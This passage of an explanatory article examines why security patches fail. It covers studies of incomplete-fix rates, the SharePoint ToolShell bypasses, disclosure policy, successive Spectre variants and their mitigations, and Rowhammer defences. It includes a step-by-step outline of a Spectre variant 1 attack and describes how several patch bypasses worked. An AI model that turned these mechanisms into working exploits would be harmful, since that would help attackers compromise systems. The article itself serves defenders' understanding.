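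Li and Paxson found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one commit. For 242 of them, all the commits came within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson assumed that these were single repairs delivered in pieces. They read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440. In 26 cases the first fix had left part of the vulnerability open. In 17 it had introduced a new error, which Li and Paxson call a "regressive" fix, and 4 cases had both problems. If the same proportions hold for all 440, about 229 first fixes were incomplete, or 7% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities in the study, and about 5% introduced new errors.

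Liu and colleagues cite the study as finding that 12% of security fixes are incomplete, apparently because they added the 7% and the 5%. That sum counts the four overlapping cases twice, and it includes patches that closed the hole but caused an unrelated error. If each case counts once, about 11% of fixes had one problem or the other.

With a sample of only 50, the incomplete share could be anywhere from about 5% to 9% by the usual statistical rule. Li and Paxson think their estimates are more likely too low than too high, because developers don't always mention the earlier fix when they correct it and the newest patches had not had time to fail. The incomplete fixes in their sample typically took half a year to correct.

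Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, automated the search for follow-up patches and reached a similar figure. Of 8,100 security patches, 476 (5.9%) needed a supplementary patch. They confirmed that 239 of the 476 could cause further security problems without the second patch. For 84.6% of the 476, the public vulnerability reports did not disclose that users needed a second patch. Electron, a widely used tool for building applications, was an exception. Its developers tried to block malicious links with a list of forbidden terms, learned that attackers could bypass the list because of how it handled capital letters, and published the correction under a new CVE number. When developers don't publicly report a correction like this, other projects keep copying the faulty version. Woo and colleagues found 302 pieces of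 incompletely patched code in the latest releases of 95 popular projects.

The lowest estimate comes from the largest collection, the 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software studied in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026). The National Vulnerability Database linked to several patches for 1,646 of them. Three researchers labelled all of these by hand and judged that 641 had been fixed incompletely, or 2.6% of the whole collection. Many of the others had several patches for harmless reasons. In 830 cases, the developers had to repeat the repair in another project or branch, such as an older version they still supported. In 128, at least one of the extra patches dealt with documentation, tests or similar matters.

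Much of the gap between 2.6% and 7% probably comes from how the researchers searched. Qi and colleagues give the time between first and last patch for 518 of their incomplete fixes, and for 336 it was less than a day. Li and Paxson would have excluded all 336 as repairs delivered in pieces. Qi and colleagues relied on the patches listed in the database, so they would have missed many of the slow corrections that Li and Paxson found in the projects' own histories. A study that counted both quick and slow corrections would presumably find a higher rate than either.

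All three studies cover open-source software, because the researchers needed to read the code and its history. Many of the flaws on Google's list are in Windows, iOS and other products whose vendors do not publish that history. There is no comparable failure rate for those patches, and no good reason to assume that they fail at the same rate as open-source patches.

### How both figures can be true

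Variants can make up a large share of exploited vulnerabilities even when most patches work. Suppose a company patches 1,000 vulnerabilities, and 50 of the patches, or 5%, each leave one variant open. Attackers exploit 20 of those variants, along with 30 flaws unrelated to any earlier patch. Variants then account for 20 of the 50 exploited flaws, or 40%.

The share is much higher than the failure rate because attackers choose what to exploit. In this example, they exploit 40% of the variants available to them. Real attackers have reason to favour variants too, because they can reuse earlier work, as in the JScript attacks.

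The 40% also depends on the number of unrelated flaws, here 30. If better defences reduce that to 10 and nothing else changes, variants make up 20 of 30 exploited flaws, or 67%. The company is safer, but a reader who saw only the share of variants could conclude the opposite. If attackers find 80 unrelated flaws instead, the share drops to 20% even though the company is worse off. Google warns of a similar problem with its totals, which can rise because defenders detect more attacks, or because a new security barrier forces attackers to use an extra flaw to get past it.

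In practice, a year's zero-days shouldn't be compared with only one year's patches, because the FreeType variant of 2020 goes back to a patch from 2014. Some variants, such as the font vulnerabilities at Apple and Microsoft, don't follow from a failed patch.

A more direct approach is to count how many exploited flaws later had variants that were also exploited, which Google's figures allow us to do roughly. Seven of the 2022 zero-days were variants of zero-days from 2021, each of a different one. Google had counted 69 zero-days for 2021, so about 10% of them had a variant that attackers were exploiting by the end of 2022. Using the later total of 106, and assuming that none of the added flaws had such a variant, the figure is just under 7%. Neither number is a true failure rate for patches, because both leave out variants that were undetected, first exploited after 2022 or never exploited.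 But both are far closer to Li and Paxson's 7% than to the 41% figure, which includes these same seven variants.

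## Why do vendors release fixes that are too narrow?

Most security patches work. When one is too narrow, the developers may have lacked the time, staff or interest to write a better fix, or the flaw may have been so hard to understand that any competent team would have missed the variants too. If tight budgets are the main cause, a company that spends more can expect fewer narrow patches, and people outside the software business can learn little from these failures. But if the main cause is difficulty, we should expect narrow fixes wherever people repair something complicated one failure at a time.

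### ToolShell

SharePoint is Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organization. Many customers use it as an online service, but others run it on their own servers, and the ToolShell attack worked only against those servers. *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it* (Pearson, 2025) traces the attack to a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, where a researcher from the Vietnamese telecoms company Viettel demonstrated it and won $100,000.

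The attack combined two flaws. CVE-2025-49706 let an attacker skip the login by sending a request with a header that named SharePoint's sign-out page as the page it came from. CVE-2025-49704 then let the attacker run code on the server. Microsoft released patches for both on 8 July, about two months after the contest.

The security company Kaspersky got around the login patch by adding a single slash to a web address, according to heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint*. Microsoft gave the bypasses their own catalogue numbers. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that CVE-2025-53771 bypasses the patch for CVE-2025-49706, and CVE-2025-53770 bypasses the patch for CVE-2025-49704. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the July update had only "partially addressed"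 the flaws.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates ToolShell in Berlin |
| 7 July | Attackers try to exploit the original flaws, as Microsoft later discovers |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases the first patches |
| 17–18 July | A wave of attacks begins, and one group starts deploying ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns customers but has no new patch to offer |
| 20 July | Microsoft begins releasing the second patches |
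| 21 July | Microsoft releases the patch for SharePoint 2016, which completes the set |

The attacks reached about 100 organizations over one weekend, according to Pearson. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) lists US federal and state agencies, universities and energy companies among the victims. Many attackers stole the server's machine keys, the secret values it uses to recognize its own data. A stolen key could let them back in after the owner installed the patch, so Microsoft told customers to replace their keys too.

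Public accounts conflict on whether attackers used the bypasses. Microsoft first said that attackers were exploiting "a variant of CVE-2025-49706", according to a copy of its notice kept by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Three days later, Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) described attacks on the original two flaws. CISA then corrected its alert to say that the bypasses were "not actively exploited", although it had added one of them to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 20 July. But Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* says that attackers "quickly pivoted to the bypass". heise suggests that they may have attacked the original flaws with something like the extra slash added. If so, the disagreement is partly about what to call the attacks. Whether the bypasses were used matters most to customers who installed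 the July patch on time. If the bypasses worked against them, they had no defence and should assume that someone may have broken in.

The narrow patch can't account for all of the damage, because attackers first tried to exploit the flaws the day before its release, so they did not learn of them by studying it. Babu reports in *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme through which it warns security companies about flaws in advance.

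It is hard to blame the first patch on haste, because Microsoft had two months to write it and then produced a better one within days of the attacks. According to heise, the first patch tried to filter out malicious addresses, while the second accepts only those on a permitted list. But the engineers who wrote the second patch had the considerable advantage of knowing that the first had failed. A permitted list is also more likely than a filter to block something customers need, and Microsoft may have been more willing to take that risk in a crisis.

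Kaspersky (2025) traces ToolShell back further, to an incomplete fix for a SharePoint flaw reported in 2020. If that is right, Microsoft had five years to notice the problem. The flaw may have been unusually hard to understand, or perhaps nobody rechecked the fix.

Microsoft also patched its Exchange mail server too narrowly. In 2021, researchers demonstrated an attack called ProxyShell at a contest. Microsoft's patches blocked attackers who had no login but left part of the attack path open. In 2022, attackers used much the same path in an attack called ProxyNotShell, which required an ordinary user's login.

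### Speed, compatibility, staffing and testing

Haste better explains narrow patches that vendors write while an attack is under way. In 2021 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows printing system, but researchers soon bypassed it, according to Duo's *Zero Day Initiative Changes Disclosure Policy for Faulty Patches* (2022). Willis (2020), who sets out Project Zero's disclosure rules, complains of vendors "papering over the cracks" but concedes that the team's own demand for faster patches may make this worse.

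The PrintNightmare patch stopped many customers' printers from working. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches* (2022), Dustin Childs says that some administrators became reluctant to install later updates for fear of breaking printing again. SANS's *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 5 February 2021* (2021) describes the same reaction to early Windows updates. After several of them broke applications, organizations learned to wait for others to report problems or to spend weeks testing. Vendors therefore have a good reason to make small changes, which are less likely to break customers' software but more likely to miss a variant.

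Childs works for the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme owned by the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. He told Duo that the main cause of bad patches was vendors moving engineers from maintaining old products to developing new ones, along with cuts to testing. His opinion is informed, because ZDI deals with many vendors, but he is an outsider, and Trend Micro sells protection against unpatched flaws.

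Childs also estimated that 10% to 20% of the flaws ZDI was buying resulted from incomplete or inadequate patches. Like Google's share of variants, this is a proportion of flaws, not a failure rate for patches. ZDI pays for bypasses, which gives researchers a reason to examine new patches closely. Brian Gorenc, who ran the programme, said some researchers offered a bypass within hours of a patch's release.

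Weak testing makes this worse. As with plexus-utils, rerunning the proof of concept shows only that the patch stops the reported attack, and Childs says many of the failed patches did that. A better test needs someone who understands the code well enough to try a different attack, and that person may already be working on the next product.

I think limited time and investment explain more of the known failures than difficulty does. The repairs that finally worked for splwow64 and FreeType were simple, and the developers could have made them the first time. Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, since almost any repair looks obvious once somebody has demonstrated the bypass. The V8 flaw involving infinity is better evidence of difficulty, because a specialist team needed three patches to fix it, but the team could have built its verifier earlier if someone had thought it worth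 the effort.

### When a partial fix is worth releasing

A vendor can reasonably argue that a quick partial fix protects more people than a complete one that arrives late. Suppose attackers are already using an exploit, and a narrow patch would take 3 days and a complete one 30. If the vendor waits, its customers are exposed for all 30 days. If it releases the narrow patch and attackers need two weeks to find a way around it, customers who install it immediately are protected for those two weeks. Less skilled attackers, who can only copy the original exploit, remain blocked until the complete patch arrives.

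The gain from a narrow fix nearly disappears if attackers can adapt in a day. Gorenc says a failed patch also draws attention to the vulnerable code while customers believe they are safe. Customers then pay for the extra work of installing a second update.

A partial patch is easiest to defend when attacks have started, the vendor tells customers what remains vulnerable, and work on the complete fix continues. Microsoft did something like this with its second round of SharePoint patches, releasing those that were ready while customers on the 2016 edition waited. The 8 July patches are harder to defend because Microsoft presented them as a fix and has not said that it knew of any attacks when it released them.

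### Changing the incentives

Researchers have some influence over vendors because they can publish what they find. Many set a disclosure deadline: they report a flaw privately and release the details after a fixed period, whether or not a patch exists. In August 2022 ZDI shortened its deadlines for flaws that result from a failed patch. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, gives the new limits:

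- 30 days for most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting or are likely to exploit.
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws if the failed patch gives some protection.
- 90 days for less severe flaws that attackers are unlikely to exploit soon.

The usual limit is 120 days. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told Duo that he could see the logic of a shorter one. The released patch helps attackers find the remaining flaw, and the vendor's engineers should need less time because they have worked on that code recently. The risk is that a team that has just written one inadequate patch will write another when it has only 30 days.

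Until 2020, Project Zero could publish a flaw as soon as the vendor had fixed it, so a vendor that finished early could lose the rest of its 90 days before disclosure. That year the team began waiting the full 90 days in every case, partly to give vendors time to look for the root cause and for variants. It also stopped granting a new deadline when a fix proved incomplete, and instead added the details to the original report, which might already be public.

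Willis (2021) found no "significant shift" in how long vendors took to develop patches during that trial, and did not report whether the patches became more thorough. Project Zero then adopted its current rule, which gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it before the team publishes the details. Willis acknowledges that the extra month makes it harder for other defenders to test the patch and find variants.

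Project Zero began its latest change, a trial called Reporting Transparency, in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor and product and gives the date of the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) says the trial is meant to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival on users' devices, the kind of delay that left Android phones exposed to the flaw in ARM's graphics driver. The trial may help with that delay, but it gives vendors no particular reason to write broader patches.

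Decent evidence suggests that deadlines make vendors faster. Google Project Zero (2019, updated since) reports that by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of its reported flaws before the deadline. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures measure speed, not whether the patches removed the flaws. ZDI promised in 2022 to track failed patches and adjust its deadlines accordingly, but doesn't appear to have published any results. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these policies makes patches more complete.

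Outsiders would struggle to measure this anyway. In Zero Day Initiative's *The February 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), the reviewer suspects that Microsoft's January patch for the Windows component Desktop Window Manager was incomplete, because attackers were exploiting a flaw in the same component for the second month running. That is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

A simpler remedy is to show the patch to the person who reported the flaw before releasing it. Project Zero offers to review patches before release, and says it has several times helped vendors correct one that was incomplete or had introduced a new vulnerability. Beer, one of its researchers, says the team also tests some patches after release when it has time. By then, attackers can study the released code too.

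Reviewing a draft takes some of the reporter's time and requires the vendor to share unfinished work, so the two sides have to trust each other. But Childs complains that large vendors are switching from conversations with researchers to automated reporting systems because these are cheaper to run.

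## Why did Spectre and Rowhammer return after each fix?

The developers who wrote the narrow patches for splwow64 and FreeType could have removed the underlying mistakes with little difficulty. Spectre and Rowhammer are harder to fix because their root causes are design choices that make processors fast and memory cheap. Spectre attacks exploit the way a processor works ahead of the program it is running. Rowhammer exploits how tightly manufacturers pack the cells of a memory chip. Engineers have understood both causes for years, but they have kept the designs and blocked particular attacks, and researchers have kept finding new ones.

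### How speculative execution leaks data

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome and keeps working, which engineers call speculative execution. This saves time when the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the processor discards the results and goes back to the correct path. Almost every fast modern processor works this way. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) describes speculating past conditional branches, where a program chooses between two paths, as the most important optimization in such processors.

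Discarding the results doesn't undo everything. The processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, and whatever it loaded on the wrong path stays there. Suppose a program contains these lines, where `length` is the number of items in the list `b`:

```
if (x < length)
    return a[b[x] * 512]
```

The check should stop anyone from reading past the end of `b`. An attacker who can choose `x` and read the list `a` can get around it as follows:

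1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of `x`, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then supplies a value of `x` that points beyond `b`, to a secret byte.
3. While the processor waits for `length`, it predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret. If the secret is 65, it multiplies this by 512 and loads item 33,280 of `a` into the cache.
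4. The value of `length` arrives, and the processor discards its work. The program never returns the secret, but item 33,280 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 items that a byte could have selected. Item 33,280 arrives fastest, so the secret is 65.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2018) showed that variant 1 of Spectre could exploit speculative execution to read the entire memory of a test program. It also showed that JavaScript on a web page could use the same weakness to escape a browser's restrictions.

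### Spectre variant 2 and Meltdown

Variant 2 exploits indirect jumps, where the program works out the destination as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from where earlier jumps went. By training that predictor, an attacker can briefly make another program run ahead at an address the attacker chooses, usually a fragment of the victim's own code that happens to load data in a revealing way. *Branch History Injection* points out that this gives an attacker more freedom than variant 1, where the processor can only take one of the two paths the programmer wrote.

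Programmers can defend against variant 1 by adding an instruction that halts speculation after each risky check, although they have to find all the risky checks. This doesn't work for variant 2, as *Triosecuris* (2026) explains, because a mispredicted jump can land anywhere in the program and nobody can protect every possible landing point.

Meltdown, made public with Spectre in 2018, involves a different mistake. Programs are not allowed to read the kernel's memory, but the affected processors enforced this rule late. According to *PerSpectron* (2026), the processor raises an error only when it makes an instruction's result final. Until then, the attacker's program can use the forbidden data to leave a trace in the cache. *ret2spec* (2018) calls this a bug in Intel's processors. Operating system developers responded by moving most of the kernel's memory out of the reach of ordinary programs.

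A manufacturer can remove Meltdown's root cause without giving up branch prediction, by having the processor check permission before the data becomes usable. That check would not stop Spectre, because the victim program is allowed to read its own secrets. The attacker only influences when the program reads them and what it does next, using branch prediction that is working as designed.

### Replacing jumps with returns

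Retpoline, the first widely used defence against variant 2, avoids the predictor that the attacker has trained. It converts each indirect jump into a return, the instruction that ends a function and goes back to the code that called it. Processors predict returns from a short list of addresses. Each call adds the address just after it, and each return takes the newest one. Retpoline first adds the address of a harmless endless loop to this list, so a wrong prediction keeps the processor in the loop until it has the real destination. Barberis and colleagues note that this gives up the prediction of indirect jumps, which makes programs noticeably slower.

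AMD recommended a lower-overhead version of retpoline for its own processors. This version placed a barrier before each indirect jump, on the assumption that the processor would then have too little time to execute instructions speculatively and leak anything. AMD later found that this was unsafe and went back to recommending ordinary retpoline.

Retpoline depends on returns taking their predictions from the list, but in 2022 the Retbleed attack showed that they sometimes don't. Trujillo and Yan explain in *TONTOU* that attackers could empty the list on Intel processors, or create a collision in the predictor for jump destinations on AMD processors. In either case, the processor predicted a return using entries that an attacker could train. Wikner and Razavi, who discovered Retbleed, measured slowdowns of 14% from the first AMD patches and 39% from the first Intel patches.

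Later defences for Intel processors refill the list of predicted return addresses when it runs out. AMD's fix sends every return through one shared return instruction, and the kernel cleans the predictor's entry for that instruction whenever a program enters the kernel. This protects the shared instruction only if nothing else can corrupt the list.

An attack called Inception broke that assumption in 2023. A processor uses its predictor before it has decoded the next instruction, so it can predict a call where the program has none. Inception trains the predictor to do this repeatedly. Each phantom call adds an attacker-chosen address to the list, and later returns go there. AMD's next fix, saferet, makes a real call just before each return, so the newest address on the list is safe. The kernel could instead flush the whole predictor each time a program enters it, but Trujillo and Yan describe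 the performance penalty as hefty.

### Isolating the predictor

Manufacturers meanwhile built a faster defence into their processors. It separates predictions by privilege, so that an ordinary program's jumps should not affect how the processor predicts the kernel's. By 2021 Linux and Windows were using Intel's version, eIBRS, instead of retpoline on newer Intel processors.

Barberis and colleagues found that this isolation was incomplete. To predict an indirect jump, the processor uses both the jump's address and a compressed record of recent branches. Intel and Arm had isolated the stored destinations but not the record. An attacker's program could therefore take a chosen series of branches and then call the kernel. The record left by those branches made the kernel's next jump match an entry belonging to a different kernel jump, so the processor speculatively ran the code at that other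 jump's destination. The researchers called this Branch History Injection (BHI) and used it to read memory from a fully protected Linux system at 160 bytes a second.

Their exploit relied on eBPF, a Linux feature that can let users run small programs inside the kernel. By the time they published in 2022, Linux's developers had begun disabling eBPF for ordinary users by default. Intel also described ways to clear the branch record on systems that needed more protection. The researchers had already found 1,177 fragments of kernel code that might replace their eBPF program, but they had not shown that any of them worked, and the vendors treated an attack without eBPF as infeasible. In 2024 the attack known as Native BHI succeeded without eBPF, which showed that disabling it was a sensible precaution but had mainly blocked the path used in the 2022 exploit. Intel then recommended clearing the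 record every time a program enters the kernel, or using a hardware control on newer processors that keeps the kernel's predictions separate from the user's record.

Clearing the record still protects only against harmful training that happens outside the kernel. *Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) showed that an attacker can get the kernel to train itself. The attack used an older, simpler relative of eBPF that lets programs install small filters in the kernel. Docker and Chrome depend on these filters, so Linux can't simply disable them. After any clearing on entry has finished, a suitable filter makes the kernel take the series of branches the attacker wants. The attack leaked 1.7 kilobytes a second on a recent Intel processor.

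Wiebing and Giuffrida also unexpectedly found two hardware flaws. In both, a direct jump, whose destination is fixed, can influence the prediction for an indirect jump. Intel's barrier, which is meant to separate one program's predictions from another's, failed to clear some of the entries that direct jumps create. Using the flaw that Intel named Indirect Target Selection, the researchers read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second and found the administrator's hashed password in about a minute. Intel changed the barrier, added an instruction that clears the branch record, and advised developers to move vulnerable jumps to positions in memory where the flaw has no effect.

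AMD's newest processors, Zen 4 and Zen 5, did better in these tests. They fetched the predicted code for an indirect jump in the kernel but did not run it, so Wiebing and Giuffrida left them out of the rest of their study. This suggests that a manufacturer can prevent speculation in one especially dangerous place without preventing it everywhere.

Two further attacks in 2025 targeted the isolation itself. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) found that Intel's processors update the predictor with a delay. The defence assumes that each prediction carries the privilege level of the program that trained it. If a program trains a prediction and enters the kernel before the update finishes, the processor can label the prediction as the kernel's. The exploit worked on six generations of Intel processors and leaked up to 5.6 kibibytes a second on one of them.

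Intel fixed this with microcode, an update to the processor's internal instructions. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* quotes the researchers' estimate that the microcode slows processors by up to 2.7%, and software alternatives by 1.6% to 8.3%. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), however, reports that results on standard benchmarks stayed within normal variation between runs. Both could be right, since 2.7% is the researchers' worst result for the microcode and may be hard to distinguish from that variation.

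The other attack, VMScape, affects cloud computing, where several customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. Existing hardware defences covered the obvious case, in which a virtual machine influences predictions in the host system, but the isolation was incomplete, according to the researchers' summary reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. The gap was in the part of the host's software that runs with ordinary privileges and manages virtual machines. According to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, an attacker could read that software's memory at 32 bytes a second on every AMD design from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on one older Intel design. The fix flushes the predictor before that software resumes, which typically slows the system by about 1%. The slowdown is small because the processor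 flushes the predictor only at this boundary, which it crosses much less often than it enters the kernel.

### The attacks of 2026

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of these defences clean or isolate the predictor before the processor uses it, and assume that nothing harmful happens in between. They named attacks on this gap TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

With saferet, the gap lasts only two instructions and tens of nanoseconds, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*. But a computer regularly interrupts whatever it is doing, for example when a timer expires, and an ordinary program can set timers. Trujillo and Yan scheduled many timers so that an interrupt would sometimes land in the gap. While the kernel handled the interrupt, they used Inception's phantom calls to corrupt the list of return addresses again. When the kernel resumed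 its earlier work, its next return used a corrupted address.

On an AMD Zen 2 processor with the latest defences, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second. Trujillo and Yan used it to look for the file of scrambled passwords and found it in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes each on average. On Intel processors, they caused wrong predictions in a test component they had added to the kernel, but did not build a complete attack. They suggest cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel would also close the gap but make the computer unresponsive.

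AMD has released a kernel patch. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) groups the behaviour with earlier attacks that Intel's guidance already covers and announces no further measures. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the attack. Intel's position is easier to defend on practical grounds, because Intel has not seen a working attack on its processors.

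The latest Spectre variant, Branch Target Reuse, became public on 29 September 2026. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it targets just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs and delete it when the program no longer needs it. Chrome's V8 contains such a compiler, though the published tests covered Linux, Firefox and Oracle's GraalVM.

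Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory. Wykorzystuje funkcję, która miała przyspieszać komputer* (2026) explains how the attack works. The attacker first gets the compiler to produce some code and runs a jump in it many times. The compiler then deletes that code and puts new code in the same memory. When the jump runs again, the processor can still use its old prediction of where the jump leads and land in the middle of a new instruction. Read from that point, the same bytes form different instructions, which the attacker has prepared. The researchers compare this to a use-after-free bug, the same type of flaw as WebKit's "Zombie".

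The researchers built two exploits for Linux, and both use the same kernel filters as Training Solo. The fixes made after Training Solo dealt with the branches a filter takes while it runs, but this attack depends on what happens after the kernel deletes a filter. Press accounts differ on how fast the attack leaks data. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 kilobytes a second, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes a second. The figures may describe different exploits.

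Linux now flushes the branch predictor when it reuses memory for JIT-compiled code. Oracle has begun randomizing where its compiler places code, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new code into the old location. According to Root.cz's *Branch Target Reuse, nový útok typu Spectre v2 cílící na JIT kompilátory*, these workarounds are needed because no current processor has a mechanism that keeps its predictions in step with changes to the code.

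Researchers discovered all of these attacks, and each requires the attacker to be running code on the victim's computer already. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how often a defence fails under expert scrutiny than of what criminals do. Each defence after retpoline relied on a specific assumption about how the processor behaves, and researchers usually had to work out the real behaviour by experiment because manufacturers had not documented it.

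### Searching for the gaps systematically

Within a year of Spectre's publication, researchers had described many variants, and vendors were addressing them one at a time. To anticipate new variants, Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues sorted the known attacks into a tree by how they work, then looked for branches where an attack seemed possible but nobody had tested it (*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, 2018).

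Attacks on indirect jumps vary in at least two ways. The attacker may train the predictor at the victim's own jump or at a different jump that the predictor fails to distinguish from it. The code that leaks the data may have the same privileges as the victim's jump or different ones. This gives four combinations, and a researcher can test any that are missing from the known attacks. Variants can also exploit predictions that aren't about branches. In one that *dfence* (2026) describes, the processor reads from memory before it has determined whether an earlier instruction has written to the same place.

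Canella and colleagues used the tree to find six untested attacks. Two were new forms of Meltdown. One got past protection keys, a feature that lets a program restrict access to parts of its own memory, and the other got past a hardware check on the bounds of a list. The remaining four were new ways of training the predictors that Spectre exploits. They built demonstrations for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and found that most defences, including some already in use, could not fully stop every variant.

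That one exercise produced six attacks, which shows that vendors could have found some variants without waiting for an outsider to report them. But a classification only helps with questions its designers thought to ask. Filling in a table of predictors and privileges would not obviously lead anyone to consider an interrupt that arrives between two instructions. Trujillo and Yan found that gap by asking what the defences had in common.

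A more ambitious proposal is for manufacturers to specify what their processors may leak. Today's processor manuals define the results each instruction must produce, but mostly omit the traces it may leave in the cache. In 2021 Guarnieri, Köpf, Reineke and Vila proposed hardware-software contracts, which list the information an attacker might learn from watching a program run. The manufacturer must ensure that the processor reveals nothing else, and the programmer must ensure that nothing on the list depends on a secret.

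For the two lines of code that illustrate variant 1, a strict contract might allow a processor to reveal only the addresses that a program reads on its correct path. The code would then be safe as written, and the manufacturer would have to prevent leaks from wrong predictions. A looser contract might also allow the processor to reveal addresses read on mispredicted paths. The processor could then stay fast, but the programmer would have to add a barrier after the check. Under either contract, someone must still prevent the leak, but the contract settles who, and each side can check its own part without knowing how the other works.

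The vendors' responses in 2026 show that this is still unsettled. Arm told Trujillo and Yan that interrupt injection counts as "passive leakage", which it does not "actively protect against". A programmer would need to know that before writing the software, and a contract would have stated it. Documentation can also be wrong. Intel describes one setting on its newest processors as an older protection switched on by default, but Wiebing and Giuffrida found that the two behave differently.

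Contracts seem to remain mainly a research tool, and no major manufacturer appears to publish a complete one for its processors. Researchers still use the idea. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025), on verifying programs, and *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), on testing processors for leaks across isolation boundaries, both cite the 2021 proposal. Such tests can show that a processor breaks a contract but can't easily show that it keeps one, for the same reason that a failed search for bypasses doesn't prove a patch comprehensive.

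### Rowhammer

Rowhammer corrupts data instead of leaking it. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge drains slowly, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains that each time the computer activates a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program activates the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can change from 1 to 0 or the reverse.

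The program needs no permission to access the neighbouring row. If that row holds the tables that record which memory each program may use, one changed bit can give the attacker control of the system. The effect has worsened as manufacturers have made cells smaller and placed rows closer together. Spacing them out again is the obvious fix, but it would mean less memory for the same money.

Manufacturers of DDR4 memory, the generation before the current one, added a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But a chip can track only a few rows at a time. If it can track four and an attacker hammers twenty in rotation, the chip will protect the neighbours of some and miss the others. Manufacturers kept the details secret, so customers could not easily check how many rows an attacker would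 need.

In 2020 researchers in Amsterdam and Zurich released TRRespass, a program that automatically tries many patterns of this kind. On some modules it had to hammer as many as 19 rows. Blacksmith, which followed in 2021, also varied how often and when it hammered each row, because a defence that samples activity at regular times may miss rows that are busy at other times. DDR5 memory at first resisted these attacks better. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack based on a study of when the defence in one manufacturer's DDR5 chips was not sampling activity. Phoenix tracked the memory's refreshes over thousands of intervals and corrected its timing whenever it fell out of sync.

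| Attack | Memory | Modules tested | Modules with changed bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRRespass (2020) | DDR4 | 42 | 13 |
| Blacksmith (2021) | DDR4 | 40 | 40 |
| Phoenix (2025) | DDR5, all made by SK Hynix | 15 | 15 |

The share of modules found vulnerable probably rose from 13 of 42 to 40 of 40 more because the search improved than because the memory got worse. TRRespass found no working pattern for 29 modules, so they looked safe, but another program might have found one. Phoenix's 15 of 15 is a strong result for one manufacturer's modules, but it doesn't give a failure rate for DDR5 in general.

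The principled fix is to count every activation of every row. Per-row activation counting, which the industry has added to the DDR5 standard, does this by giving each row its own counter. *Loaded Dice* (2026) explains that when a counter reaches a set limit, the memory sends an alert, and within 180 nanoseconds the computer has to pause its normal requests while the memory refreshes the rows at risk. An attacker can't overwhelm the tracker by activating many rows, because every row is counted. *Loaded Dice* reports that two designs based on this scheme give strong protection even for memory in which fewer than 100 activations can change a bit.

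This fix doesn't remove the physical cause, which is that activating a row drains its neighbours. The counters only ensure that the memory refreshes those neighbours in time. But unlike a filter for known patterns, the scheme covers any order in which an attacker might activate the rows, provided the manufacturer sets the limit correctly. As cells shrink, that limit has to fall, and the memory has to pause more often.

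Counting also slows the memory even when nobody is attacking, because it has to read, increase and rewrite a counter at every activation. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the average slowdown at 8.4%, and *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports up to 10% for earlier designs. Another design, Chronus, keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip, which recovers much of the speed but can use over 10% more energy. All these figures come from researchers proposing alternatives with lower overhead, who have some interest in showing that the standard scheme's overhead is high.

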